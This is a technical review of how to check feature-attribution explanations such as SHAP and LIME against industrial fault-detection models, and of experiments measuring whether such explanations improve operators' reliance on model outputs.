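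This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithms only receive variables that SHAP has already selected. The graphs also cannot include the temperature of the incoming cooling water, since no sensor records it. *Root-KGD* avoids this limitation by adding the plant's equipment and pipes to the graph. For fault 4, it gives the highest scores to the cooling-water flow and the cooling-water stream. Seeing the stream ranked this high gives an operator a reason to check the water supply before touching the valve.

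## Checking an explanation against the model

To find out whether SHAP or integrated gradients described the Tennessee Eastman model correctly, an engineer would have to run the model on chosen inputs and compare its scores with what each explanation implies. The engineer would start with the checks that take the least work, because an explanation that fails them is not worth testing further.

| Check | What a failure looks like |
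|---|---|
| The attributions sum to the output | The base value and attributions total 0.70 for an alarm scored at 0.90 |
| Repeated runs agree | A different input comes first when someone reruns the software |
| Near-identical inputs get similar explanations | The ranking changes though the readings and the score have barely moved |
| Removing highly ranked inputs changes the output | The score stays at 0.90 after the top inputs return to normal |
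| A model with a known answer is explained correctly | An input that the model never reads gets a large attribution |
| Two methods agree | One method ranks coolant flow second and another ranks it last |

### Sums, repeats and neighbours

SHAP's base value and attributions should add up to the model's output, apart from rounding. If they add up to 2.20 for an alarm with a score of 0.90, the attributions probably explain the log-odds, ln(0.90/0.10), instead of the score on the operator's screen. Passing this check proves little, because swapping the attributions of temperature and pressure would leave the total unchanged, and Kernel SHAP forces the total to match the output. The equivalent check for LIME compares the surrogate's score with the model's score for the alarm.

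To check for sampling noise, the engineer reruns the explanation on the same input with a different random seed and looks for changes in the features' ranking or the signs of their attributions. Drawing more samples should make these changes disappear.

A stricter check also retrains the model. If two thermocouples, A and B, always agree, one training run may produce a model that uses A and the next an equally accurate model that uses B. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that always puts A first is wrong about the model that uses B, one that follows the model can change with each retraining, and one that declares a tie leaves the pair unranked. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the inputs differently, which is known as the Rashomon property.

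If an engineer retrains the model every month, a new sensor at the top of the explanation's list may mean only that the new model uses the other of two redundant sensors. This is not much of a problem for a plant that runs one fixed model, since the explanation only has to be faithful to that model.

For the check on near-identical inputs, *Evaluating explanations*, a blog post about control systems, suggests sampling inputs close to the original and measuring how much their explanations differ. By the post's criterion, the explanation system is unstable if the explanations differ a lot while the output barely changes. Comparing the outputs is essential because an abrupt change in the explanation can reflect an abrupt change in the model. Suppose the reactor alarm counts temperatures above 190°C as high, and pressure and coolant flow are already abnormal. Between 189.9°C and 190.1°C, the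 score jumps from 0.20 to 0.90, and SHAP's value for coolant flow jumps from 0 to 0.30 as a result.

Two inputs can have the same score and still need different explanations. With normal coolant flow, the score is 0.20 if only the temperature is just over its limit, and also 0.20 if only the pressure is. SHAP correctly attributes the score to temperature in the first case and to pressure in the second. LIME's explanation, however, can change at the edge of one of its bins even where the model has no such boundary. An engineer who finds different explanations for two similar inputs therefore has to check the model's scores between them before blaming the explanation.

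### The deletion test

The deletion test returns inputs to normal one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall early, so a lower average counts as better. SHAP ranks the reactor's inputs as temperature (T), coolant flow (F) and pressure (P). These are the results for all six possible rankings of the alarm that scored 0.90:

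| Order of restoring | After one input | After two | After three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, F | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| T, F, P (SHAP) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| F, T, P | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| F, P, T | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| P, T, F | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| P, F, T | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.367 |

SHAP's order scores better than the average of the six, which is 0.233, but it is not the best. The best order puts pressure above coolant flow, although low flow added 0.60 to this alarm and high pressure only 0.10. This happens because the model multiplies temperature by flow, so flow has no effect once the temperature is normal. Restoring flow second therefore leaves the score at 0.20, while restoring pressure second removes the last 0.10. An engineer who chose between explanations by this test alone would pick one that leads the operator to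 check pressure before coolant flow.

The test removes inputs in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how quickly the score falls. Because it removes each input only after all those ranked above it, it underestimates the importance of any input that works jointly with a higher-ranked one.

Running the test in reverse favors SHAP's order instead. The engineer starts with a normal reactor, makes the inputs abnormal in ranked order and looks for a high average score. SHAP's order gives scores of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.633. Putting pressure second gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.467. Starting from the alarm and restoring each input separately also supports SHAP's order, since the score falls by 0.70 for temperature, 0.60 for flow and 0.10 for pressure. But restoring inputs separately fails when two sensors are redundant. Running all three versions is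 useful because disagreement between them suggests that inputs act jointly or duplicate each other.

All three versions use only the ranking, so attributions of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05 would score the same as SHAP's 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. *Evaluating explanations* proposes a stricter test: change an input that the explanation presents as important and see whether the output changes as predicted. If "as predicted" means by the size of the attribution, exact Shapley values fail for the reactor's coolant flow, whereas LIME with a very narrow kernel would pass. The engineer therefore has to decide what an attribution is supposed to mean before testing it.

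*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) criticises LIME and sampled Shapley values for running the model on synthetic inputs unlike its training data. The deletion test has the same weakness. When the score falls, the removed input may have mattered, or the model may be behaving arbitrarily on a combination of inputs absent from its training data. If the test replaces removed inputs with the same values as the explanation did, it will not reveal this arbitrary behaviour.

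One alternative is to remove the highly ranked inputs from the data and train a new model without them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who use explanations often have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it. The results also describe the new model instead of the original. If the original uses thermocouple A, a model trained without A will use thermocouple B and be just as accurate, and this would wrongly suggest that A did not matter to the original.

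### Models with known answers

A wrong explanation is easiest to recognise when an engineer already knows the right one. For a linear model, the software's SHAP values should match the formula for that case. For the reactor alarm, the engineer can run the software on the eight-row table, with a normal reactor as the reference, and expect values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. An extra column of random numbers that the model never reads should get a value of zero. These tests catch mistakes such as columns in the wrong order or the wrong reference data.

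In a simulated plant with a known fault, the engineer knows what is wrong with the plant but not necessarily how the model depends on each input. To test the explanation, the engineer needs a simulator in which that dependence is also known.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses logic to get known answers about which inputs are relevant. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs whose current values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. No input can be dropped from such a set without losing the guarantee. With the reactor's alarm threshold at 0.50, high temperature and low coolant flow together guarantee that the alarm sounds. Pressure belongs to no such set, so it is irrelevant to whether the alarm sounds, though SHAP gives it 0.10 of the score.

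Their main example is a decision tree with four on/off inputs. In a plant, it could be a faulty-sensor alarm that sounds when exactly one of three redundant switches has tripped, unless a maintenance bypass is on. When all four inputs are off, the alarm is silent and would stay silent if someone turned on the bypass, so the bypass is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 0.17, the largest of the four, while each switch has −0.12. The explanation still passes the sum check.

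This happens because SHAP's calculation also includes coalitions in which the state of the switches is unknown. In those coalitions, learning that the bypass is off makes an alarm more likely, so the bypass gets credit.

The calculation treats all 16 combinations of the inputs as equally likely, which would not be true in any plant. If each input is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, the Shapley value of the bypass falls to 0.004 and that of each switch is −0.044. The ranking is then correct, although the irrelevant bypass still gets slightly more than zero. Realistic reference data would have prevented the worst of this failure.

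Marques-Silva and Huang also analysed every function of four on/off inputs except the two whose output never changes. There are 65,534 such functions, each with 16 possible combinations of inputs, which makes 1,048,544 cases.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
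| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input ranks above all others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

For someone reading a single explanation, the share of cases matters more than the share of functions, which the paper emphasises. Measured by cases, reversed pairs are common, but an irrelevant input rarely ranks first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that reversals occur with any number of on/off inputs, but leaves their frequency to further research. Neither result gives the rate for trained fault classifiers, which are unlikely to resemble randomly chosen on/off functions.

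### Replies and proposed corrections

Critics could object that the examples are artificial, since they treat classes as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer with models that output ordinary numbers, including ones whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Their smallest example has two inputs. Rescaled to an alarm score, it works like this:

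| A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

When both inputs are 1, changing only B leaves the score the same, while changing only A raises it to 0.90. Yet SHAP assigns 0 to A and 0.10 to B when the reference data consists of the four rows, all equally likely. Better reference data would not help here. Using the first row as the reference, where both inputs are normal, gives A 0.20 and B 0.40, which still ranks B above A.

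Another objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures of importance, so they need not match. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that it is hard to see what meaning the values could have that would not mislead people. It cites an earlier claim, made in support of Shapley values, that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. But that property holds only for an input with no influence in any coalition, and B has an influence when A is 0, so its nonzero value follows from SHAP's definition. The critics are still right that an operator who sees 0.40 beside B and 0.20 beside A will probably check B first, even though B has no effect on the present score.

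Huang and Marques-Silva first set out these problems in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Later papers from this line of work trace the problems to v(S), the value assigned to each coalition, and keep Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) replace the average output with values based on logic. In one version, a coalition has value 1 if its readings guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For the faulty-sensor alarm, each switch then scores one third and the bypass scores zero. For the reactor alarm, temperature and coolant flow score 0.50 each and pressure scores zero.

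For an operator who wants to know why the alarm sounded, that is arguably a better answer than SHAP's. But it does not explain why the score was 0.90 and not 0.80, and it is difficult to compute for large models. The guarantee must also hold for every possible input, including ones that the plant cannot produce. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that its versions of v(S) are at least as hard to compute as the original, though it also offers simple changes to the SHAP software that give the scores some of the desired properties. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review the corrected scores as an alternative for high-stakes decisions. An engineer could already use them for a small decision tree, but they are much harder to compute for a network with 1,200 sensor inputs.

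### The impossibility theorems

Even a correctly computed attribution may still not answer the engineer's question. Two models might both give a pump a failure score of 0.25 when vibration is at its average of 2 mm/s and 0.65 at the current 6 mm/s. In the first model, the score rises steadily by 0.10 per mm/s. In the second, it climbs to 0.75 at 5 mm/s and then falls by 0.10 per mm/s. With 2 mm/s as the reference, SHAP attributes 0.40 to vibration in both models, so the engineer can't tell from that value whether slightly more vibration would raise or lower the score.

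*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the same requirement as local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

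The theorem also has conditions on the data and the model:

- The inputs vary continuously near the reading in question.
- Some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes that the engineer is asking about.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the reading with many different behaviours elsewhere, as neural networks can.

Under these conditions, no method of inferring a model's local behaviour from its attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because for any attribution and any local behaviour, the class of models contains one that has both.

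This worst-case result shows that a rule cannot work for every model in the class, but not how well it works for the models people actually train. It does not apply to linear models, since most methods describe them correctly. The theorem also does not cover the reactor alarm, because the alarm's inputs have only two values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would cover inputs with more than a few values.

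In one experiment, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then checked these predictions by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and rerunning the model.

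SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the model's gradient (how fast its output changes at the current reading) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments used a version of LIME that samples close to the input, so the standard package may not have the same advantage.

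Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the score can change no faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can change the score by 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect 92% of the time and never report one that is absent. With ten inputs, a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 queries, or 20 seconds at a millisecond each. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a few suspect sensors but not for a whole time window.

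### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To compare the explanations, they looked mainly at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods.

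Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top k inputs on each list. They count how many inputs appear on both lists, and how many of those also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of inputs, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs in the same order. When the reactor's abnormal readings are rare, the LIME package ranks the inputs as temperature, pressure, coolant flow, and SHAP ranks them as temperature, coolant flow, pressure. The lists share one of their top two inputs, their rank correlation is 0.50, and two of the three pairs are in the same order.

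They then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models of four datasets. They used enough samples that sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement. The results depended heavily on the type of data:

- For images divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of the top patches in common.
- For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
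- For tables, agreement ranged from strong to very weak. In a dataset about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some of the people.

Counting shared inputs can overstate how well the methods agree. The defendant dataset has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger in a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and it was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. Some disagreement is therefore likely at a plant with dozens of sensors and a nonlinear model. On the Tennessee Eastman process, Gravanis and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients differed for four of the 20 faults.

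Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the pump model whose score peaks at 5 mm/s, the gradient at 6 mm/s is negative but the SHAP value is 0.40, because the gradient describes the effect of a slight increase in vibration and the SHAP value describes the difference from average running. LIME and Kernel SHAP can also agree and both be unfaithful to the model, since both run it on artificial inputs and can be misled by the same odd behaviour there.

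In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who use explanations in their work, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An engineer can do better by choosing the method that fits the decision, or by running the model on the change the operator is considering.

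*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. Operators would then see fewer contradictory explanations. But if developers train a model for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Faithful explanations of false alarms

A developer can also build a harmful model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless, so a buyer has reason to test the model's behaviour as well as its explanations.

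A model can be wrong about the plant even when the explanation of its score is faithful. For example, the reactor's flow sensor might stick at a low reading while the temperature and pressure really are high. The model then gives a score of 0.90 and triggers a false alarm. With the true flow, the score would have been 0.30 and the alarm would have stayed silent. The SHAP values still add up correctly, stay the same on every run and match the known answer for this model. When the engineer changes the flow input to normal, the score drops by 0.60, as it should. None of these checks reveals that the alarm is false, which can be discovered only by checking the coolant by some means other than the stuck sensor.

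## Measuring whether explanations improve operators' reliance

Even a faithful explanation can help or harm an operator's response to a false alarm. If a stuck sensor causes the alarm and the explanation attributes it to low coolant flow, the operator may check the flow by other means, or may accept the explanation and shut the reactor down. To find out which happens more often, researchers need an experiment in which people use the same model with and without explanations.

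### Asking people how much they trust a model

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A common one, Trust in Automation, covers six aspects, including how reliable and how predictable people think the system is. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead asked for a single trust rating from 0 to 10 after every decision, so they could track changes in trust.

In one experiment, medical doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with help from a simulated AI assistant that was right 71% of the time. The doctors made a first diagnosis, saw the assistant's, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. The researchers counted only cases where the first diagnosis differed from the assistant's. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses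 when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust therefore went with more reliance on the assistant, whether it was right or wrong, though something else, such as a doctor's confidence that day, may have influenced both trust and reliance.

Trust scores only loosely predict whether people follow an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust scale and how often they followed the advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation.

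Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review collected ratings of this kind, including trust, confidence and usefulness. They conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate. For instance, people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Counting which outputs people follow

Measuring reliance requires both the share of the model's correct outputs that operators follow and the share of its wrong outputs that they overrule. Testing whether explanations improve these rates requires a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations.

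Suppose a model judges whether a reactor is in a normal state, and it is right 90% of the time. To keep the example simple, assume that following a wrong output leaves a fault unattended, while rejecting a correct one costs only an extra check. Without explanations, operators follow 93.5% of the correct outputs and overrule 86.4% of the wrong ones. The developer then adds explanations that make every output sound convincing, and operators follow 99% of the correct outputs but overrule only 40% of the wrong ones. These are the results for 1,000 decisions:

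| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed, out of 900 | 842 | 891 |
| Wrong outputs overruled, out of 100 | 86 | 40 |
| Right decisions | 928 (92.8%) | 931 (93.1%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 58 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 14 | 60 |

Accuracy rises slightly, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust, since the operators now agree with the model far more often. But the number of faults left unattended more than quadruples. The explanations prevent about 49 needless checks but lead operators to leave about 46 more faults unattended. They do more harm than good if an unattended fault is more than about 7% worse than a needless check, and in a chemical reactor it is many times worse.

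A real plant would have to count operators' errors on alarms and all-clears separately. An operator who dismisses a true alarm rejects a correct output, which can be as dangerous as accepting a false all-clear. An explanation could reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

The rate at which people overrule wrong outputs is also harder to measure because a good model produces few of them. Someone who sees 30 outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time will see about three wrong ones. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong outputs, which at that accuracy means about 1,000 decisions. It takes more decisions if only a few people make them. A less accurate model, like the assistant that was right 71% of the time, produces errors faster. But participants who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious than operators who have used a reliable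 model for years.

### What the person would have decided alone

An operator who overrules a wrong output may have seen through it, or may have ignored the model altogether. To tell these apart, many experiments ask for a first answer before showing the model's output. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use this first answer:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the model's answer, among those where they were wrong at first and the model was right.
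- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their answer, among those where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

Suppose operators are initially right in 70 of the 100 cases where the model is wrong. If they keep their answer in 56 of those 70, relative self-reliance is 80%. If it falls to 40% when operators see explanations, the explanations are leading them to abandon correct judgements.

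Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this two-step procedure. However, making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is itself one of the few methods that the review lists as improving appropriate reliance. A control-room operator normally sees the alarm and its explanation together, so the two-step experiments may make operators look more careful than they would be at work.

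The answers an experiment allows also affect what it can measure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people often read the evidence and ignored the AI system. They therefore changed the choice to using the AI's prediction or doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. An operator has a similar option, such as asking a colleague to look at the valve. An experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" cannot show whether an explanation prompts people to make that check.

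### What the LIME paper tested

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from husky dogs. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the model learned to recognise snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten of the model's predictions, two of them wrong, and answered questions about the model. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

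| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as something the model might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust was appropriate because the model was bad. But the study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had already suspected that the model was using the snow. Some of the change may have come from the second look, or from students taking the repeated question as a hint. The study also had no good model, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped students tell good models from bad ones or just made them more critical.

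A second experiment did include a better and a worse model. Crowd workers compared the faulty newsgroup classifier with one trained on the same data after the researchers removed many of the misleading words. On new web pages, the faulty classifier was right 57.3% of the time and the other 69.0%. On the original test messages, the faulty classifier scored higher, at 94.0% against 88.6%, so anyone who relied on that test would have chosen the worse model.

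The workers saw explanations of six predictions from each classifier, with up to six words in each explanation, and most chose the better classifier. Each combination of explanation method and way of picking examples had 100 workers. LIME did better than a simpler method that removes words one at a time. However, every group saw explanations, so the experiment did not compare LIME with having no explanations.

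In a further test, crowd workers read explanations and marked words that the faulty classifier should not use. After three rounds of deletions and retraining, which took just under 11 minutes of worker time per classifier, the classifiers were much more accurate on the new web pages. In all three experiments, people judged or improved a whole model.

An operator has to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested this decision only with simulated users. They randomly labelled a quarter of the words untrustworthy, and treated a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user recognised every untrustworthy word in a LIME explanation and worked out what the LIME surrogate would predict without those words. LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than the other methods on every model and dataset. This shows that its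 explanations contain useful information for a reader who already knows which inputs to distrust and can calculate the surrogate's prediction without error. An operator under pressure may not know which inputs to distrust or do the calculation correctly.

### What the SHAP paper tested

Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for an outcome and compared their answers with the output of SHAP and other methods, but they did not measure trust or reliance.

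In one task, 30 people learned about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 if the patient had neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. In the other task, 52 people divided a prize of $5 among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The prize depended only on the best result. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

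People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the claim that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, at least when they know the whole rule and there are two or three inputs. But nobody in the study had to decide whether a prediction was wrong, and a natural division of credit could make a wrong prediction more convincing.

### SHAP and alerts

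In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave people a task much closer to responding to an alarm. Participants saw only cases that a model had flagged and judged whether each flag was correct. The two experiments had 159 participants, mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning.

In the first experiment, a random forest used five facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 participants judged ten flagged cases from the facts and the model's score, then judged each again after seeing its SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A further statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round of cases, the participants reported nearly the same mental effort on a nine-point scale, 4.74 without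 SHAP and 4.81 with it.

In the second experiment, 57 people judged predictions of whether school students would pass mathematics, based on 13 inputs. Each participant saw some cases with SHAP values and others without. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but this result is much less informative. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so it is compatible with substantial harm or benefit.

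The explanations did change what people thought about. When SHAP gave a large value to a student's number of absences, 11 of 29 people mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who judged the same case without SHAP. In the first experiment, participants who found an explanation intuitive treated it as evidence that the prediction was correct. Operators face the same risk when a flow sensor is stuck.

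Weerts and colleagues report overall accuracy, which combines the correct flags people accepted with the wrong ones they rejected. As in the invented reactor case, both numbers can change a lot while their total stays nearly constant. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that SHAP did not help students judge these alerts more accurately, but it does not show whether their mistakes became more dangerous.

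### Eight versions of SHAP

A later study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared different ways of replacing absent inputs. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from several datasets, one of them made up of real financial transactions. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP, all shown in the same layout, and then decided whether the case was risky and reported how confident they were. The researchers, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 reviews.

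The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, and for clarity it means higher odds than for the average explanation.

| How SHAP replaced absent inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With values from whole reference rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
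| With each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| By conditioning on the inputs present | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out moderate effects. With whole reference rows, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be anywhere from about half to slightly above the odds with no explanation. Professional analysts reviewed a typical case about 12% faster than the other participants but were not measurably more accurate.

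Confidence rose clearly with the versions based on averages, conditioning and counterfactuals, which are altered cases that would have received a different prediction. The increase with whole reference rows, the usual choice in Kernel SHAP, could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract describes a consistent rise. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. Their result makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because people can feel surer of their decisions without accepting more wrong scores.

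The study also compared people's ratings with technical measures, including a version of the deletion test. Explanations that scored better on these measures were not clearer to people and did not make them more confident. An engineer can use the deletion test to look for errors in an explanation, but has to test separately whether operators can use the explanation.

### Other experiments with people

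Weerts and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see a model's internal workings were less able to detect its mistakes on unusual cases. This is worrying for a plant, where most dangerous situations are unusual. But the participants saw how the whole model worked, not attributions for one prediction.

Bansal, Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People using an AI system about as accurate as themselves did better than they or the system did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

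Technical training does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP and another tool for understanding models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study had no group working without explanations, so it did not measure how explanations affect decisions.

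Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*. They had 328 visitors to an artificial forest at an Austrian art festival play a mushroom-picking game on a tablet. An app classified each mushroom from a photograph, and the players decided whether it was edible and whether to pick it. Players who also saw visual explanations made better decisions about both than players who saw only the app's classification. The two groups' trust in the app did not differ significantly.

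The experiment replicated the improvement in decisions found in an earlier online study, which makes a chance result less likely. But the players saw two kinds of explanation together, feature attributions and examples of other mushrooms, so the benefit could have come entirely from the examples. Decisions also improved without a measurable change in trust, which shows why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

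*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports reliance on wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But as in the invented reactor case, people did not catch more errors. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

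### Combining the results

Individual experiments disagree, so a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, might give a clearer answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. MIT Sloan counts 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether people were given explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

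Comparing the team with the model alone does not show whether explanations help people who already have a model, because a team could improve with explanations and still do worse than the model alone. In the invented reactor case, the model alone is right 90% of the time and the operators with persuasive explanations are right 93.1%, so this method would count the explanations as part of a successful combination. It does not separately count the 60 wrong outputs that the operators follow.

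Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 publications to see whether people had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only ten publications included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. The table shows the results for conditions with explanations. The effect is the difference between the human–AI combination and the better of the human or the AI alone, measured in standard deviations.

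| | Number of results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results than the better of the two alone. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when they should follow an explained output. This is reasonable, but none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern did remain when the researchers accounted for the study characteristics in the original meta-analysis.

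In industry, feedback on a decision may come quickly, late or never. A maintenance engineer who opens a pump soon learns whether the forecast was right, but one who leaves it running may wait months. An operator who shuts down a reactor may never learn whether it would have run away. An inspection operator hears about a missed defect only if the customer reports it, and by then nobody may remember the explanation. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, so adding feedback to an explanation system will not always help.

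### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments made different comparisons. The husky study compared students before and after explanations, while the newsgroup study compared explanation methods with each other. Weerts and colleagues compared the same model with and without SHAP, which is the comparison a plant needs when it already has a classifier and is deciding whether to add explanations.

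Whether an explanation helps also depends on the relative skill of the operators and the model. If a fault classifier is much better than the operators, they will usually be wrong when they disagree with it, so an explanation that persuades them to follow it will usually help. The explanation will usually do harm in the few situations where the classifier is wrong, which could include faults absent from its training data. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the classifier's performance on those faults because they are rare.

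The laboratory results are difficult to extend to experienced operators. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, which was acknowledged as a limitation in about half. Seven used simulated AI systems. An operator with 20 years at a plant has far more knowledge to draw on when reading an explanation than a student judging strangers' incomes. But the professional fraud analysts did no better than the other participants, so experience alone may not be enough. Some experiments, including one at Siemens, have tested workers on tasks from their own industry.

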